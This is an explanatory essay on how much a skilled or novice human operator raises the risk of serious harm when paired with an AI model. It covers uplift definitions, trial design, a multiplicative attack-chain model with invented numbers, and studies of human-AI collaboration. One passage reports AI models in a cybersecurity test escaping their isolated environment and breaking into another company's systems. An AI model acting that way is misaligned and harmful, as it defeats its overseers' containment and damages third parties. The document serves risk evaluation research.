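# People who supply the skills a dangerous AI model lacks: how far the pairing raises the risk of serious harm

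## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. The companies that build them test new models for their ability to help cause serious harm, especially through biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Many of these tests ask the model questions and grade its answers. Some researchers think such tests have an important gap because they leave out the person using the model, who may be good at the things the model does badly.

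Suppose a small brewery wants to know why one of its yeast strains has stopped making a flavour compound. A language model can explain the chemistry, list the usual causes and suggest a measurement to tell them apart, but it can't do the lab work. Over three weeks it may also lose track of which sample came from which batch, or base a theory on a strange reading from a contaminated flask instead of discarding the flask. The brewery's technician has never studied yeast genetics, but she handles cultures every day, keeps a careful notebook and can smell when a culture has gone off. The two together might well find the fault, though neither would get far alone.

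Real models are uneven in roughly this way. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but benefited less from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in reading raw results, because the tidy charts in published papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary lab work. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the document Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, describes the model as strong at synthesis but with weaknesses in strategic judgment and in separating workable approaches from unworkable ones.

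Researchers call a model with uneven abilities jagged or spiky. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the unevenness by scoring a model on each task in standard deviations above or below a human average, then taking the spread of those scores. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both, and the spread fell to 0.91. Two tasks picked for illustration cannot establish a trend, but they show that a gap a person would have had to fill can close between one model and its successor.

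The claim is that a model's danger depends on who uses it, so testing the model alone can understate the danger. Hardly anyone disputes the first part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a model's capability as neutral in itself, and as risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. The second part is empirical and could be false. It holds only if some operator (the person who directs the model toward a goal and does what it cannot do) succeeds at a harmful task with the model, where the model would fail alone and the operator would probably fail without it.

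### What the person brings

The claim comes in three versions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

In the simplest form of the pairing, the model gives instructions and an operator with little training carries them out. Whether this can work depends a good deal on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the example of the subtle visual cues that a practised worker uses to judge the timing of a reaction.

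Another kind of operator supplies planning and judgment. This person keeps a long project in order, decides which of the model's suggestions to try, and notices when a result makes no sense. The people who most need a model's expertise are usually the least able to check it, so this kind of operator needs general competence, meaning experience running difficult projects and the ability to design a test of a suggestion without being a specialist in its subject.

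The reverse can also happen: the model supplies the one piece of expertise that an otherwise capable operator lacks. A professional team might have a laboratory, money and patience but no one who knows a particular technique. In its June 2026 account of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a developer's judgment about its own product, but it concerns operators like this team rather than amateurs.

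A trial in which students fail at lab work is evidence against the claim that an operator can do the physical work a model cannot, but it is very little evidence about a professional team with one gap in its expertise.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, describes an actor's distance to harm in terms of ladders and gates. This description fits all of these cases. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it. The actor's expertise, money, materials, staff and access already form part of the ladder, and a model adds rungs. The distance that matters is the one remaining between the top rung and the gate, and it is very different for a novice and a state laboratory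 using the same model. The height of the gate represents only how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be.

Musheno offers this picture as analysis and doesn't use it to measure anything. One weakness is that it makes the rungs look interchangeable. Someone with nine of ten necessary things may be as stuck as someone with five, if the missing one is enriched uranium. CSIS comes close to this point when it says that a model may explain enrichment without supplying centrifuges.

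### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have had, usually the internet. Organisations use the word loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to help for bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the difference between one model version and another. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people with experience of uplift studies, calls the term a misnomer because uplift can also be zero or negative.

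To measure uplift, researchers need a control group that does the same task without the model, normally with internet access. A person who means harm already has a search engine, textbooks and forums, so a comparison with a group that lacked internet access would overstate what the model adds.

It has become harder to keep AI out of the control group, since search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some studies therefore restrict the control group to "2023 level online resources", and that participants may consult a commercial chatbot after hours anyway. If they do, the measured uplift will usually shrink. A control group with the internet of 2023 shows what AI as a whole has added since then, while one with today's internet shows what the tested model adds to the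 AI already available. A series of new models could each look harmless on the second measure while the total uplift kept growing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

A harmful answer from a model is not by itself uplift, because the same facts may be a short search away, or the operator may be unable to understand the answer or act on it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, 527 participants wrote plans in four weapons domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some used an unreleased model and others used ordinary internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. The experts rated the instruction in the model-assisted work as expert-level or better in 69%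 of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Nobody carried out a plan, so that finding applies only to written work. Amazon reports that after it added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds.

The definition of "novice" matters a great deal, and it varies between studies. A novice generally has little or no training in the field of the task, but Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college-level course, so someone with no science education would not have qualified. They also excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. An expert has advanced training or professional experience, usually at doctoral level in the biology studies. Skill with AI is separate from expertise in the field, and a professor may have very little of it.

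### Steps, chains and two ways to state a gain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to work, and end-to-end completion means success at every step. Because the chances at each step multiply, a large improvement at one step can leave the chance of completion very low. Help can raise that chance most at the bottleneck step, where a given operator is most likely to fail, and this step varies by operator. Morris and colleagues observe that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill. One can read this as reassurance about a model with one great strength, or as a reason to worry about pairing it with an operator who has the other skills.

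Studies report gains in relative or absolute terms. If 2 people in 100 finish a task with the internet alone and 6 in 100 finish it with the internet and a model, the relative gain is threefold and the absolute gain is 4 percentage points. If, in another group, 40 in 100 finish without the model and 60 with it, the relative gain is only 1.5-fold, but the absolute gain is 20 points. Which figure matters more for public safety depends on how many people like those in each group exist and how many of them would try. Developers' risk thresholds alone do not determine which matters more.

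A ratio of odds is also easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures. CSIS quotes a trial in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. If 10% had succeeded without the model, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 34% with it, or 3.4 times as high. If 50% had succeeded without it, the rate with it would be about 82%, which is less than double.

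### Testing the pair instead of the model

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the claim. They object that red-teaming, which means attacking a model with prompts until it produces forbidden content, stops when the content appears. It therefore doesn't show whether a user could do anything with the content, or could have done as well with a search engine. They want every study to include at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model.

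From these come two ratios. The uplift ratio is $U = \mathrm{HAI}/\mathrm{H}$, the performance of the pair divided by that of people without the model. The synergy ratio is $S = \mathrm{HAI}/\max(\mathrm{H}, \mathrm{AI})$, where the pair must beat whichever of the two does better alone. The difference between them matters a great deal here. If $U$ is large and $S$ is about 1, the person may simply be passing on the model's work, and a test of the model alone would have given fair warning. Only when $S$ rises above 1 has the pair done something that neither the person nor the model managed separately. A trial that compares people with and without a model, but never runs the model by itself, can establish uplift and still leave this open. (Physical work is a simpler case: a model with no equipment scores zero at the bench, and the two ratios come to the same thing.)

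Vaccaro and colleagues would put safety ahead of the usual caution about false alarms. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. They want a finding of "no effect" to rest on a test that the effect lies within stated bounds, not merely on a failure to find one. Since no one may run the real attack, they also want researchers to show that performance on a harmless stand-in task predicts performance on related tasks. Because human trials take months, they suggest estimating uplift for minor new model versions from benchmark scores, with new trials as spot checks.

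All of this seems sensible, but the ratio is fragile. The proposal gives $U \geq 5$ as an example of an effect worth detecting. On a plan graded out of 100%, $U$ cannot reach 5 if the control group earns more than a fifth of the marks. The published ratios in the proposal's review run from 0.94 to 2.5, and they mostly compare marks of this kind. If nobody in the control group succeeds, $U$ becomes infinite, which the proposal treats as a flag for a new capability. Yet some of these studies are tiny, and one in the review had only eight people per condition. If each of eight people had a 10% chance of success, all eight would fail about 43% of the time, and a single success with the model would then raise the flag. Printing the success counts next to the ratio would remove most of the trouble.

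### Why the person may not help

A person may add little, because models can now do most of the work on some tasks. In a case CSIS describes, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. People had set the underlying objectives, but the models carried out much of the attack by themselves. In such cases it is right to test the model alone, because an operator has few gaps to fill.

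Handover loss is the part of a model's ability that is lost because the operator asks badly, misreads the answer or cannot tell when it is wrong. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift in someone who had never used such tools, though six months of practice might change that. Errors by the model make the loss worse. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which a beginner is badly placed to catch. This weakens the idea that the operator only needs to do the physical work. The finding is less reassuring about the future, because better models can correct wrong advice, even if they may not be able to make up for missing tacit knowledge.

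Or the pair may still lack a material, a facility or a skill that is essential to causing the harm. This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because good advice on the other steps cannot make up for the missing one. But the argument has to be made separately for each route to harm. Another interviewee warned that a study finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

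Controlled trials can show what a model adds for a particular group of people. Desk trials test answers and written plans, while laboratory and cyberattack trials test practical work on safe stand-ins. General studies of people working with AI show how often the pair does better than the better of the two alone. Records of real crime and misuse show what people with harmful intent managed to do, but they have no control group, so they cannot show what those people would have managed without the model.

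## How a person and a model can complete a task that neither could alone

Economists have a standard model for work that fails if any one part of it fails. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In Kremer's model, a product takes $n$ tasks, and a worker's skill at a task, $q$, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker does that task. A $q$ of 0.95 might describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. Expected output is proportional to all the $q$s multiplied together, so halving the skill at two tasks cuts output by 75%, however good the workers are at everything else.

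Kremer wanted to explain why incomes differ so much between countries, but his model carries over to an attack chain quite directly, since every step of the chain has to succeed. Write $p_i$ for the chance of success at step $i$. If success at one step makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of end-to-end completion is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Someone with a 90% chance at each of ten steps finishes only about 35% of the time.

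Now give that person an AI model. Let $h_i$ be the operator's chance at step $i$ and $a_i$ the model's. If each step goes to whichever of the two is better at it, the pair's chance is

$$P_{\text{pair}} = \prod_i \max(h_i, a_i)$$

A person and a model do better together than either does alone if each is better than the other at some step and no step is beyond both of them. This rule can overstate how well the pair will do, because it assumes that each step always goes to whichever is better at it and that nothing is lost when one passes work to the other.

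### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table only illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from any study. The skilled operator runs projects well and is good with equipment, but lacks the specialist knowledge for this task.

| Step | Skilled operator | Novice | Model | Skilled operator with model | Novice with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
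| Specialist knowledge | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Physical work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Troubleshooting | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Judgment | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **All five steps** | **1.9%** | **0.02%** | **0%** | **36%** | **2.2%** |

The model alone never completes the task because it cannot do the physical work. The skilled operator completes it about one time in fifty alone, and more than one time in three with the model.

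The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by about 112 and the skilled operator's by about 19, but the skilled operator gains 34 percentage points and the novice only 2. The relative gain depends only on the steps that the model takes over. For the skilled operator, the model multiplies the chance of success on the specialist knowledge step by 8 and on troubleshooting by 2.3, or about 19 together. The novice starts lower on both steps, so the multipliers are 16 and 7, or about 112 together.

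The absolute gain also depends on how well the person does the steps left to them. The novice's chances of success at planning, physical work and judgment multiply to 0.04, so even a flawless adviser on the other two steps would raise the novice's overall chance to only 4%. The same adviser would raise the skilled operator's chance to about 65%.

Help at one step also changes which step is most likely to fail. Without the model, both the novice and the skilled operator are most likely to fail at specialist knowledge. With it, the novice is most likely to fail at physical work, and more knowledge hardly helps. Raising the model's knowledge score from 0.8 to a perfect 1 lifts the novice's chance of success only from 2.2% to 2.8%. If a later model scored 0.9 at planning and judgment, the novice's chance would rise to about 9%, while the skilled operator, who already scored 0.9 at both, would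 gain nothing. Progress on a model's weak points could therefore make a skilled partner less necessary, though physical work would still limit this novice's chance to 20%.

The results depend on the starting numbers, some more than others. If the skilled operator's specialist knowledge were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the pair would still finish 36% of the time, but the operator alone would finish nearly 10% of the time. The relative gain would drop from 19-fold to under 4-fold, so much less of the danger would be due to the model, even though the pair would be just as dangerous.

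### Losses at the handover

The figures so far assume that the operator gets everything the model can do. Suppose instead that the skilled operator gets only 80% of the model's ability at each step the model supplies. Specialist knowledge falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and troubleshooting from 0.7 to 0.56, so the pair's chance of finishing drops from 36% to about 23%. A novice who cannot check the answers might get only half of the model's ability. Halving it at both steps cuts the novice's chance to a quarter, from 2.2% to about 0.6%.

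Handover loss therefore reduces how much a model narrows the gap between the novice and the skilled operator. Without the model, the skilled operator is about 97 times as likely to finish as the novice. A model that passes on all of its ability would reduce that ratio to 16, but with these losses it falls only to about 41.

In one study, most of this loss happened when people put their questions to the model, before they had a correct answer to misread. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people exam questions to answer with a chatbot's help, then examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o always answered these questions correctly when it received their full text directly, but it gave the user the correct answer in only 36% of the conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear one. A main reason was that users asked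 a related but different question, often leaving out information the model needed.

These were quiz questions with a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer, so participants didn't have much reason to keep asking. An operator with a goal and several months could rephrase the question, and one who knows the field would more often notice that the first answer was wrong. More may be lost between the model and the operator in some physical tasks, because a model can diagnose a failed experiment only from what the operator reports, and a beginner may not know which details to report.

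For some steps, trials can estimate the share of a model's ability that reaches the people using it. Researchers give the same written or computing step to the model alone and to people who have its help and could not do the step unaided, then divide the people's success rate by the model's. Troubleshooting at the lab bench has no clean model-alone score, because a person has to describe to the model what is happening there.

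### Does multiplying fit the task?

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, model the same kind of pairing without multiplication. They split each skill into deciding what to do and doing it. In their main examples, they average the errors over the whole job, which succeeds if the average stays under a threshold. In one example, one worker scores 0.5 and 0.4 on the two parts, the other scores 0.4 and 0.5, and each succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who combines the better half of each succeeds almost always, because near the threshold a small rise in average ability changes most attempts from failure to success.

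Averaging scores across skills lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. That may be fair for a programmer's working week, but it's a poor fit for a task with an essential step, where a zero on the skill that step needs should make the overall score zero. Real tasks can fall between the two. A good planner may find a route that avoids the step they are bad at, so the task no longer depends on it.

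### Second attempts and unseen errors

The product gives the chance of success on a single pass, but people try again when they fail. Leaving out retries is probably the example's most important simplification. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a model of firms that divide a sequence of steps between workers and AI. A worker repeats an AI step until it succeeds. If each attempt takes time $t$ and succeeds with chance $q$, the step takes $t/q$ on average. When the AI runs several steps in a row and the worker checks only the final output, a failure at any step means the whole run must be repeated, and the expected time becomes $t/(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k)$.

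In the invented example, suppose each of the five steps takes a week and the operator repeats whatever fails. Ignoring handover loss, the skilled operator with the model needs about 6 weeks on average if each failure is visible immediately, and about 14 weeks if failures are visible only at the end. The novice with the model needs about 12 weeks in the first case and more than four years in the second.

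So a 2.2% chance of success on one attempt may offer little protection against a persistent novice who can see what went wrong. But retries usually use up money and materials, and each gives somebody another chance to notice. A person who failed because they misunderstood the method will also tend to fail the same way again, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Retrying is usually easier in computing than in laboratory work, so accounting for retries should raise the estimated chance of success more for cyberattacks than for biology.

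The gap between 12 weeks and four years comes entirely from noticing errors. Kremer describes a similar check in Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable, so he did not waste his own time on a bad start. An operator who instead accepts a plausible but wrong answer at the second step may spend months on physical work that cannot succeed.

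Help from a model can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people who had AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors than people who judged the same items unaided. The comparison was observational, so it can't prove that the help was the cause.

A person short of time may give the model a step that the person does better. In one numerical example from Demirer and colleagues, the fastest arrangement gives the AI a step at which it succeeds only 30% of the time, although a person would do that step faster if it stood alone. Handing it over lets a single check at the end cover three steps, which cuts the total time from 35.4 units to 15.6. This works because another attempt takes only the time to prompt and check. If each attempt uses up scarce material, the person has more reason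 to keep the step.

Researchers can record how many attempts each participant needs and ask them at each stage whether they think the step has worked. A trial that counts only final successes within a few days leaves out both measures.

### Shared gaps and outside help

The pair gains nothing at a step where both are weak. If the model's specialist knowledge were 0.1, the same as the skilled operator's, the pair would finish the task about 4.5% of the time instead of 36%. If the task also had a sixth step, such as getting hold of a controlled material, and both had a 1% chance at it, the pair's success rate would fall from the original 36% to about 0.4%.

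People and models share gaps more often than they would by chance. In Shi and colleagues' collection of safety-related judgments, unaided groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and a model on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows theoretically that the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair can outperform both the person and the AI alone. At moderate overlap, an AI below that range misleads the person more than it helps, and one above it would do better without the person. Researchers have to test the person and the model separately at each step to find a shared gap, because the pair's final score cannot show which step failed.

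In other cases the stronger-party rule is too strict. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. But he makes an exception for backups, such as a second person who can fly the plane if the first fails. A person and a model can sometimes back each other up too. If both attempt a step independently and can recognise which attempt worked, the chance of success is $1-(1-h_i)(1-a_i)$, which is higher than either chance alone. Doing this on all five steps would raise the skilled pair's chance of success from 36% to about 45%, though the shared errors that Shi and colleagues found would reduce the gain.

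The model may also improve the operator's work on steps it doesn't help with directly. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb start from Kremer's product and assume the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the rest. If the model saves an operator weeks of reading, the operator could spend them practising the physical work, and the 0.2 or 0.8 in the table would then be too low.

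Hired help can replace the model or add to it. If the novice recruits a technician who scores 0.8 at physical work, the novice's chance of success with the model rises from 2.2% to about 9%. Without the model, the same recruit would bring the novice's chance to less than 0.1%. But if the skilled operator could have hired a specialist with a score of 0.8, the operator's chance would have been about 16% without any AI, and the model's relative gain would shrink from 19-fold to 2.3-fold. Outside help can therefore make the attack more likely while reducing the model's uplift. An accomplice is hard to find and may tell others about the plan, so a study whose control group can consult a cooperative specialist would understate what the model adds for someone working in secret.

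The extra help could also come from another model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) reports that people can misuse models in combination even when each was judged safe on its own.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The steps are seldom quite independent. Someone who is careful at one step is usually careful at the next, and a sound plan makes every later step easier. When successes cluster like this, the chance of finishing is higher than the product of the chances at each step, though it can't exceed the chance at the weakest step. That limit is 70% for the skilled operator with the model, compared with a product of 36%, and 20% for the novice with the model, compared with 2.2%. The product could therefore be a considerable underestimate, especially for novices.

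Averages over a group can hide the same effect. Suppose half the participants in a trial have an 80% chance of completing each of two steps and the other half have no chance at either. The average success rate is 40% at each step, and multiplying the averages suggests that 16% of the group will finish both. But 64% of the capable half should finish, which is 32% of the group. A few talented amateurs can therefore make a mostly unskilled group more dangerous than its average scores suggest.

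Celis and colleagues also find that stronger links between abilities raise the chance of success when that chance is below a half, but lower it when it is above a half. The lowering results from their use of an average and a threshold. If every step in a chain must succeed, positive links can only raise the chance of success.

Dependence between steps matters for trial design because end-to-end completion is often too rare to measure directly. If novices with a model really did succeed 2.2% of the time, a group of 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of producing no successes. Researchers can learn more from the same people by testing each step separately and starting everyone with a correct result from the previous step. Multiplying the step success rates then estimates the completion rate, but misses any tendency for the same people to succeed at several steps. Recording which participants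 succeed at which steps would reveal some of that tendency. Letting some participants attempt the whole chain would also show what happens when people have to build on their own mistakes.

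## What general studies of people working with AI show

The worked example assumed that the better of the person and the model does each step. Experiments on ordinary work suggest that people often fail to divide the work this way. On average, people do better with an AI system than without one, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

### Does the pair beat its better member?

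The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results measured as accuracy, error rates and quality marks, the meta-analysis expressed each difference in standard deviations. Pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

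The pair scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creation tasks, and the true average effect for those tasks could easily be zero, though the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each answered the whole question and the person made the final decision.

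Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. One team used the same interface for several tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The results probably differed because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore advice about it. If so, handover loss should be larger for a novice than for a skilled operator.

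Most of those AI systems were older classifiers and predictors. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had covered 420 papers by October 2026. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few papers test the model by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, the result is close to the older one, even though the two sets of papers hardly overlap.

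Neither average is strong evidence against the danger of pairing a person with an AI. The 2024 analysis left out the tasks that matter most here, those that the person or the AI cannot do alone. Only three of its experiments gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks fixed in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. In the 2026 data, experiments with some division of labour had better results against both baselines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone treat this as a pattern to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

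### Who gains

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. A 2023 draft reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled agents. The assistant was an early one, and agents could ignore its suggestions. It was built on GPT-3, according to an outside summary, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). The rollout wasn't a randomised trial, so the comparison assumes that the performance of early and late recipients would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

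This narrowing of the gap between weak and strong workers is called skill levelling. It may happen because the assistant passes on what the best agents already do. Levelling may also have been easy here because a new agent can follow any of the assistant's advice just by typing a reply.

Other studies of ordinary work have more mixed results. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI improved the exchange with customers but not how well their problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) gave economics students writing and data tasks and found that those with advanced digital skills did better with ChatGPT. Getting good work out of a model can itself take skill, in which case the people who most need help may not be the ones who gain.

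Experts can even lose time when they use AI on work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects where they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and when it was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the slowdown was worse on the tasks the developers knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and said it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

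The model added little that these people lacked. The same may not be true of software work in general. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that 96 Google engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI, although with a wide margin of error.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using AI agents that could carry out long stretches of work. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for ten returning developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Lower pay may have added to this, and people running several agents at once found it hard to report their time. The 2025 slowdown is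 therefore probably out of date, but the second trial does not give a reliable figure to replace it.

Users' own reports are not a reliable measure of how much AI helps them. After the first trial, the developers whom AI had slowed down believed it had made them 20% faster. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier result in mind.

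### Trusting a wrong answer

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer without the checking it needs. Even professionals do this in their own field. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 in a 2023 randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half the consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned clearly higher marks for quality than those without it.

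The other half analysed a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of those working without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and a short introduction to writing prompts. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but their combined rate was about 19 percentage points below that of the group without AI. Graders still rated the AI users' answers as more coherent, so coherence was a poor guide to correctness.

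The researchers chose this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and later models may well solve it, so the 19-point loss doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants now. But it shows that experience in a field may not keep someone from accepting a plausible mistake.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined whether the form of the help matters. They gave more than 420 members of the public questions on subjects ranging from science to detecting deception, and compared their answers with those of GPT-5-mini. The model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of three people. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them.

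The team then took 122 questions on which the model was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right. Where it was wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who always knew whether to trust the model or the unaided people would have scored 53.3%, but the participants had no reliable way to tell whose answer to use.

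In a second method, the model split each question into parts, and people answered mainly the parts where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 18 on very hard academic questions, but fell by nearly 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The method failed completely at detecting deception. The model divided up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but never created a separate part for the main question of whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

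So dividing the work can work better than showing people a finished answer, but only if whoever divides it understands the task. A capable operator might divide it better than the model did. But the groups of questions are small, and the paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the parts, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from hiding those answers.

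### A partnership that the machine outgrew

For a while, a person and a chess program together could play much better than the program alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted matches in which players could consult a chess program. An online tournament in 2005 admitted any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Much of the amateurs' skill lay in deciding which positions the programs should examine further and comparing what different programs recommended.

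Chess programs kept improving, and the best are now far stronger than any person. Someone who overrules one during a game will usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow programs, people can still direct long analyses, but most top games end in draws and any human contribution is hard to see. Because this history comes from tournaments rather than controlled experiments, we can't use it to date when people stopped helping.

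In chess, partnering with a human came to add less because the programs got better, so the best play available kept improving. For a hazardous task, a model that no longer needs a skilled operator would be more worrying than one that does. Chess also suits machines unusually well, because a program can do the whole job.

### What carries over to hazardous tasks

Like the people in these studies, attackers should find it hard to recognise a wrong answer, since wanting to do harm doesn't make anyone better at checking chemistry. Their self-reports should also be unreliable, so an attacker who believes that a model helped may be as mistaken as the developers in METR's study were.

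Nearly all the tasks in these studies ended in text, code or a choice, and the model could often have done the whole task alone. The usual finding that adding a person to a stronger AI worsens the results does not apply in the same way to laboratory work, because the model cannot do the physical steps. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces the advantage of pairs to differences in ability and to information that only one partner has. Both are present in the laboratory, where the person can see and handle the experiment.

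Secrecy could make a model either more or less helpful to someone planning harm. The developers in METR's study usually sent finished work for review to a colleague, who could catch the model's mistakes. A person hiding a plan has fewer people to ask, so errors are more likely to go unnoticed, but the model is also more valuable as a substitute for a colleague. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.

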